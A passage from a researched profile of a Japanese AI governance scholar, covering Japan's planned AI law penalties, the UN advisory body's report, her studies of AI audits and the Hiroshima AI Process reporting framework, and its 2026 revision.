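A working group under the Expert Panel began to review the Act on 28 October 2026. On 11 November officials presented a first draft, which 日本時事新聞 (Nihon Jiji Shimbun), a small news site, described in *AI法見直し、高性能AIに安全確保の義務と罰則付き命令を検討 政府の作業部会が素案* (2026). The draft would require companies with AI above a certain level of capability to take safety measures and report to the government, which could issue recommendations, and orders backed by penalties.

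The group received a fuller outline on 18 November. Nihon Jiji Shimbun reported the next day that it covers AI that could play a central part in serious harm, such as cyberattacks or terrorism with chemical, biological or nuclear materials. It also covers harm from AI that behaves unexpectedly. Foreign companies would be included if people in Japan used their services to a certain extent. The outline sets no capability threshold. EU law presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took at least 10²⁵ computing operations, and state laws in the United States, including California's, start at 10²⁶.

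A company that neglected safety would not be punished for that alone, but it could be if it then refused to provide a report or defied an order. The outline keeps the policy of promoting AI and rejects regulation of AI development and use as such. It justifies the new powers partly on the grounds that some companies, which it does not identify, had declined to cooperate with the government's inquiries under Article 16.

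AI developers gave the working group different advice. Anthropic's Japanese subsidiary said that voluntary measures were not enough and supported clear rules and government oversight for developers of the most advanced models. Google advised against a rigid approach and asked the government not to impose requirements that companies must meet before releasing a system.

On 27 November the government outlined the draft bill. Jiji Press reported in *Japan to Revise AI Law to Introduce Penalties* (2026) that providers of advanced AI would have to take measures against cyberattacks, and that the government wanted to finish the bill early and submit it to the Diet. Faisal said in *Japan Gives Its AI Law Teeth* (2026) that the maximum penalties would be a fine of 100 million yen (about $628,000) for companies and a year in prison for individuals, and also mentioned on-site inspections. A fine of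 that size would be trivial for the largest developers, so the inspections and the threat of prison might matter more to them.

Ema did not ask for penalties in her remarks from September 2025 to April 2026, which predate the proposal. Her incentives and the new powers could work together, since rewards can encourage companies that want investment, and orders can be used on companies that ignore the rewards. But the refusals to cooperate are evidence against relying on voluntary rules alone, because investors cannot reward good governance, and a ministry cannot check it, if a company will not answer questions.

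### The OECD, the Global Partnership on AI and the United Nations

Ema's profile on the OECD's AI website lists her as a member of its Expert Group on AI Risk and Accountability and of a working group on the future of work at the Global Partnership on AI. The OECD is an organisation of mostly wealthy countries that develops common policies, and the Global Partnership is an intergovernmental body that merged with the OECD's AI programme in 2024. Both memberships may be out of date, because the profile also describes her in the present tense as a member of the council that released its principles in 2019.

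Her most prominent international post was on the UN advisory body, which Secretary-General António Guterres set up in October 2023 with 39 members from governments, companies, universities and civil society. Kitano, her colleague on the AI Strategy Council, was also a member. Guterres chose the members from a pool of nominees, so "appointed" is more accurate than "elected", the word used in Ema's CV and OECD profile.

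The body published its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, in September 2024. The report's main complaint was that most of the world had no part in making the rules. Of seven prominent international AI initiatives outside the UN, seven countries, including Japan, had taken part in all, while 118 countries had taken part in none. The body made seven recommendations:

- an independent international scientific panel on AI
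- a regular dialogue between governments and others on AI governance
- an exchange where standards bodies, companies and governments could coordinate technical standards
- a network of centres to train officials and researchers
- a global fund to help poorer countries obtain computing power, data and skills
- a common framework for the use of AI training data
- a small AI office within the UN Secretariat

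The members did not recommend a new international agency with enforcement powers, though they thought one might become necessary if the risks grew. Their report therefore relied on shared knowledge, dialogue and help for poorer countries, an approach close to Ema's own. Because the report was a collective work, it does not show which proposals she favoured.

The UN General Assembly took up the first two recommendations in August 2025, when it created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and a global dialogue on AI governance. The Center for AI and Digital Policy, a research and advocacy organisation based in Washington, endorsed Ema for the panel. Matsuo was appointed instead in February 2026, and is the only Japanese member among the 40 listed on the UN's *Panel Members* page. The panel's co-chairs are the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa. Most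 of the other members come from computer science and engineering, but a few work on subjects closer to Ema's, including the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh and Sonia Livingstone, an expert on children's rights in the digital world.

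## Studies of AI audits and company reporting

Ema's proposal to reward well-governed companies depends on whether outsiders can identify them. Since 2022 she has studied AI audits and companies' public reports on how they manage AI risks, both of which could help outsiders do this.

### The 2023 proposal on AI audits

In June 2022, Ema and five colleagues started a study group on AI audits at the Institute for Future Initiatives. Three of the six worked for Deloitte Touche Tohmatsu, an accounting firm that might later sell such audits. The group met online about once a month, interviewed experts, and published its policy recommendation, *Advancing AI Audits for Enhanced AI Governance*, in October 2023.

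The group defined an AI audit as an independent check of an AI system or of the organisation that provides it. Auditors of a system examine the trained model, its training data and sometimes the hardware, because a facial recognition system can fail if its camera is poor. When auditing an organisation, they look at its rules, staff training and procedures, for example checking whether anyone approved the test results before release. Both kinds of audit can cover fairness, transparency, safety, security and privacy.

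Either a company's own audit department or an outside firm could do the audit. Internal auditors can step in as early as the planning stage, but they must be independent of the people who build the system and of those who manage its risks. External auditors usually start work after a system's release, and the group wanted them to be available earlier so that companies could fix problems before release. It expected auditors to work in teams, because hardly anyone knows enough about all of auditing, machine learning, law, ethics and the client's industry. It also worried about liability. If an auditor approves the AI in a self-driving car and the car then crashes, the auditor might have to pay, and few people would accept that risk without insurance or some legal protection.

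The group tested its ideas on an imaginary service that uses job applications and recorded interviews to decide whom to hire. An employer can later see how well the people it hired have done, but not how the rejected applicants would have done, so nobody can fully measure the software's accuracy. An auditor could confirm only that the software stays within set limits of accuracy and meets a chosen definition of fairness, though the public might expect an audit to guarantee that it is free of bias. In the group's example, the auditor and the company's management had chosen the definition of fairness. Ema has said in public talks that she wants society to choose it.

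In its recommendation, the group called for an institutional system for AI audits, training for auditors, and regular updates to the standards and methods as the technology changes. The system would need rules on when audits take place, who pays when several companies have built a product together, and how one country's standards fit with another's. The group also wanted a new qualification for AI auditors.

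It found that companies had little reason to pay for an audit that no law required, and that auditors had little reason to take on the liability, but it did not call for compulsory audits. As of September 2023, Japan had no law requiring AI audits, and auditors had no agreed standard for conducting them. The group's analysis implies that voluntary audits would probably spread slowly.

### The Hiroshima AI Process and its questionnaire

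Reporting is cheaper than auditing, and by 2025 there was an international scheme for it. The G7 governments had launched the Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) at their Hiroshima summit in May 2023. Later that year they agreed on guiding principles and a voluntary code of conduct, which lists eleven actions for developers of advanced AI. These include looking for risks before release, publishing what their systems can and cannot do, and helping users recognise AI-generated content.

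The OECD opened the HAIP reporting framework on 7 February 2025, after a pilot with 20 organisations in ten countries, according to CAIDP's *Hiroshima AI Process*, a page by the Center for AI and Digital Policy. The first version had 39 questions in seven areas:

- identifying and evaluating risks
- managing risks and keeping information secure
- publishing information about advanced AI systems
- governing the organisation and handling incidents
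- labelling AI-generated content and tracing its origin
- research and investment in AI safety
- benefits for people and the wider world

Organisations choose whether to take part and how much to say, and the OECD publishes their answers in full. Under the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, the Secretariat checks that the organisation is in an eligible country, has answered every question and has provided working links, but "will not assess or verify the substance". The organisation attests that its answers are true to the best of its knowledge. The OECD can remove an organisation from the list if its answers turn out to be false or if it acts against them, though someone outside the Secretariat would usually have to discover the problem.

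### Interviews with the first companies to report

By the end of April 2025, 19 organisations had reported. Ema worked with Fumiko Kudo, who works on the ethical and legal issues of technology at the University of Osaka, and Toshiya Jitsuzumi, a professor of policy studies at Chuo University, to study these organisations' experience of reporting. *Preliminary Insights and Recommendations for HAIP Reporting Framework* (Ema, Kudo and Jitsuzumi, 2025) describes online interviews with staff from eleven of the 19, held in April and May and lasting about 30 to 45 minutes per company. The interviewees, most of whom had written their company's report, spoke anonymously and for themselves. On 3 June the researchers discussed the results at the University of Tokyo with most of the interviewees, government officials, academics and members of Japan's AI Safety Institute, which develops methods for testing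 AI.

The companies had written for five different audiences.

| Audience | Examples | What companies hoped to gain |
|---|---|---|
| International bodies | The G7 and the OECD | Visibility and alignment with international rules |
| Policy makers | Ministries and regulators | Trust and influence on regulation |
| Business partners | Corporate clients and outside developers | Clearer contracts and responsibility for risk |
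| The general public | Consumers, shareholders and students looking for jobs | Trust and a better reputation |
| Their own staff | Employees in different departments | A shared understanding of AI governance |

Many interviewees valued the last of these. To answer the questions, departments had to talk to one another and agree on who was responsible for what. Some companies mostly rearranged information they had already published, while others had to collect theirs from scratch. Staff at several Japanese companies found it hard to explain the exercise to colleagues, and the deadline fell at the end of the companies' financial year.

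The questions confused many of the companies, which did not know whether to describe a particular AI model or company-wide policy. Those that both developed and used AI were unsure which role to answer for. One report was about 10 pages long and another about 60. Some interviewees suggested a limit on length, but others liked the vagueness because it let very different organisations take part. The meaning of words such as "safety" and "quality" also varied between reports.

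The strongest disagreement was over comparing the reports. Some participants objected strongly when the researchers showed the June meeting a set of criteria and a sample ranking. Companies feared that a simple score would ignore the differences between their businesses, and the researchers concluded that rankings could discourage organisations from reporting at all.

### Credit for reporting, without a score

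Ema and colleagues responded to the objections with proposals for three groups. Companies should state at the top of a report which audience it is for. The OECD and the G7 governments should remove repetition from the questionnaire, offer guidance and publicise the scheme, for instance by letting participants use a HAIP logo, holding an annual summit in Hiroshima and appealing to investors. Auditors, rating agencies and journalists should avoid crude scores and take each company's industry and culture into account. The researchers also planned a glossary.

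Their argument against scores relies on Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, which holds that a measure stops measuring well once it becomes a target. If a rating agency gave points for every safety test a company mentioned, companies would mention more tests, perhaps by splitting one large test into five small ones, and their scores would rise without anything becoming safer.

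This is a good reason to distrust a simple score, but it also applies to the researchers' own proposals. They wanted people to treat reporting as commendable in itself, with a logo as a possible reward. A company could then earn the logo by submitting even a vague report. The proposals also conflict with each other, because they ask investors to value the reports but give them no easy way to compare them.

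A more basic problem is that if nobody checks the reports, companies may get credit for good writing rather than good practice. In the handbook that Ema's team published later, Koichi Takagi of the telecoms company KDDI describes giving the questionnaire to a generative AI model, which drafted answers from public sources within seconds. Staff made the final checks and decisions. This is a sensible way to save time, but it means a polished report is weak evidence of how much work a company has put into safety.

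Ema and colleagues agree that verifying what companies publish is a fundamental prerequisite, but suggest that external audits could take place under schemes separate from reporting. One reason to separate them is that small companies might never report if they had to pay for an audit first. But in 2023 Ema's study group found that the standards, trained auditors and incentives for such audits were mostly missing. Unless those gaps close, most reports will go unchecked if audits are kept separate.

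An American review supports this concern. For *The HAIP Reporting Framework*, a study for the Brookings Institution, Bogen, Kerry and colleagues (2026) read all 24 reports available by late November 2025 and received 110 survey responses. They found most answers "high-level and difficult to verify". Companies described their safety tests but rarely gave results such as error rates, and most did not clearly separate what they already did from what they planned. The review blames the questions as well as the companies, since many questions asked whether an organisation did something but not how.

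Bogen and colleagues recommend that reports say which parts an outsider has audited, who did it, when, and what they found. This looks like the best compromise, because a company could still report without an audit, but readers would know which claims no outsider had checked. CAIDP goes further and wants the G7 governments to turn the HAIP principles into enforceable law, because it believes voluntary commitments are not enough to protect human rights.

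The interviews cannot settle whether the reports improve safety. All eleven companies had chosen to report and to be interviewed. Seven were Japanese and four American, and in a few cases the only interviewee worked for a company's Japanese branch. The eight organisations left out included Anthropic, the Canadian telecoms company TELUS and a South Korean school, and most or all of the eight had not replied in time. The study therefore had no one from the five other countries on the list. It also did not cover companies that had decided against reporting, whose reasons matter most for a voluntary scheme. Bogen and colleagues found that fewer than half of the 17 organisations that had helped design the framework had submitted a report. Meta was among those that had not.

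### Who should check, and help for newcomers

On 18 July 2025 the researchers discussed checking companies' reports at a meeting in Vancouver of the international network of AI safety institutes, which are government bodies that study and test AI. By then they had also interviewed Anthropic. *Transparency and Integrity in HAIP Reporting Framework* (Ema, Kudo and Jitsuzumi, 2025) divides the work among three groups. The safety institutes, the OECD and the UN would help companies write accurate reports. Government agencies and courts would act against unfair or deceptive claims. Civil society, journalists, academics and the market would look for false claims.

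This is more specific than the July paper. If courts treated a false report as deception, a voluntary report would carry some legal weight, because a company could still choose not to report but would take a legal risk by lying. The weak point is detecting false reports, since a journalist can compare a report with a company's public behaviour but cannot see whether an internal test took place. The safety institutes have more of the technical knowledge needed, and the plan gives them an advisory role, offering templates, tutorials and consultations before and after a report. The slides list Japan's safety institute among Ema's affiliations.

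Rakuten, a Japanese internet company in the study, later gave the three researchers, Ema, Kudo and Jitsuzumi, a Rakuten Technology Excellence Award, which it announced on 10 November 2025. Rakuten said the award recognised their work to raise awareness of international AI governance as part of the Hiroshima AI Process.

Later that month, Ema, Kudo and Jitsuzumi (2025) published *Transparency Report for AI Governance Handbook*, a guide for companies that had never reported. It explains the scheme to executives, then takes the staff who do the work through it step by step. A worksheet gives example answers and has space for a deadline and the name of the person responsible for each question, so that a coordinator can send it round the departments. The handbook repeats that the reports are not for ranking companies. It presents the lack of a required audit as an advantage for small firms and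 encourages companies to admit what they have not yet done.

That last piece of advice could make the reports more useful, since readers need to know where a company falls short. But companies will follow it only if they don't lose business by being honest. The handbook states that investors value honesty over perfection. That may be true, but the 2025 interviews were with the companies that wrote the reports, not with investors.

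At the launch on 27 November, Ema said that producing a report is one of the conditions for earning trust but does not immediately create it, according to Tokyo College's *Building Trust through AI Governance and Transparency*. She called the report a "living document" that companies should keep revising, an idea close to her earlier work on dialogue.

By then she was promoting the scheme as well as studying it. Naohiro Furukawa of the AI company ABEJA told the audience that Ema's invitation was a key reason his company had reported. He had been solely responsible for AI governance there since 2020, and answering the questions made him notice things he had overlooked. He also found some of the wording hard to understand, including the OECD's term "unreasonable risk". Like the interviews, his experience suggests that reporting makes a company examine itself, which is the best-supported benefit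 of reporting. This benefit does not depend on outside checks, but the evidence for it comes from people who chose to take part.

Yoichi Iida, an adviser at the communications ministry who had been a driving force behind HAIP, thanked Ema's team for the handbook because companies have to report in English, which many Japanese companies find a burden. The ministry later described the handbook in its guide *広島AIプロセス「報告枠組み」参加に向けた手引き* (roughly "a guide to joining the HAIP reporting framework", June 2026).

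### Version 2.0

The OECD launched version 2.0 of the framework in Paris on 28 May 2026. It had tested the new version with organisations from seven countries and wanted to attract more small and medium-sized companies. According to the ministry's guide, 25 organisations, nine of them Japanese, had reported under the first version by 1 May, and 57 had signed up by the launch, promising to report under the new one. The OECD asked for reports by 1 September so that it could include them in its next review (OECD, 2026).

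Version 2.0 meets some of the 2025 proposals better than others.

| Proposal in 2025 | Version 2.0 |
|---|---|
| Name the intended audience | The questions depend on the organisation's role: developing models, developing applications or deploying AI. The launch announcement does not mention a label for the audience. |
| Shorten the questionnaire | The structure is simpler, and multiple-choice questions accompany the written answers. The seven areas remain. |
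| Publicise the scheme | The OECD launched it alongside a G7 ministers' meeting and published the names of organisations that had signed up. |
| Avoid crude scores | The OECD still does not judge the answers. |

The division by role addresses one confusion the interviewees reported, because companies no longer have to guess whether a question is meant for developers or for users of AI. It does less to clarify the audience, since two developers can still write for different readers.

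Ema and colleagues presented their proposals at an OECD workshop on 11 June 2025, well before the new version, and their summary, *The HAIP Reporting Framework: Feedback on a quiet revolution in AI transparency*, is on the OECD's website. But the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* attributes the revision to "stakeholder feedback and the results of a pilot phase" without naming the study. Others had asked for similar changes. In January 2026 Bogen and colleagues recommended different guidance for different roles and a mix of structured and open questions. These recommendations are closer to the OECD's changes than the Tokyo proposals were. The study may have contributed to the revision, but no specific change can be credited to it.

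The new format may also bring back the rankings that the companies feared. Anyone can count multiple-choice answers and rank companies by them, which was much harder with essays of 10 to 60 pages. Because the answers would be no easier to verify, a company that ticked the right boxes could rank above one that described its problems honestly.
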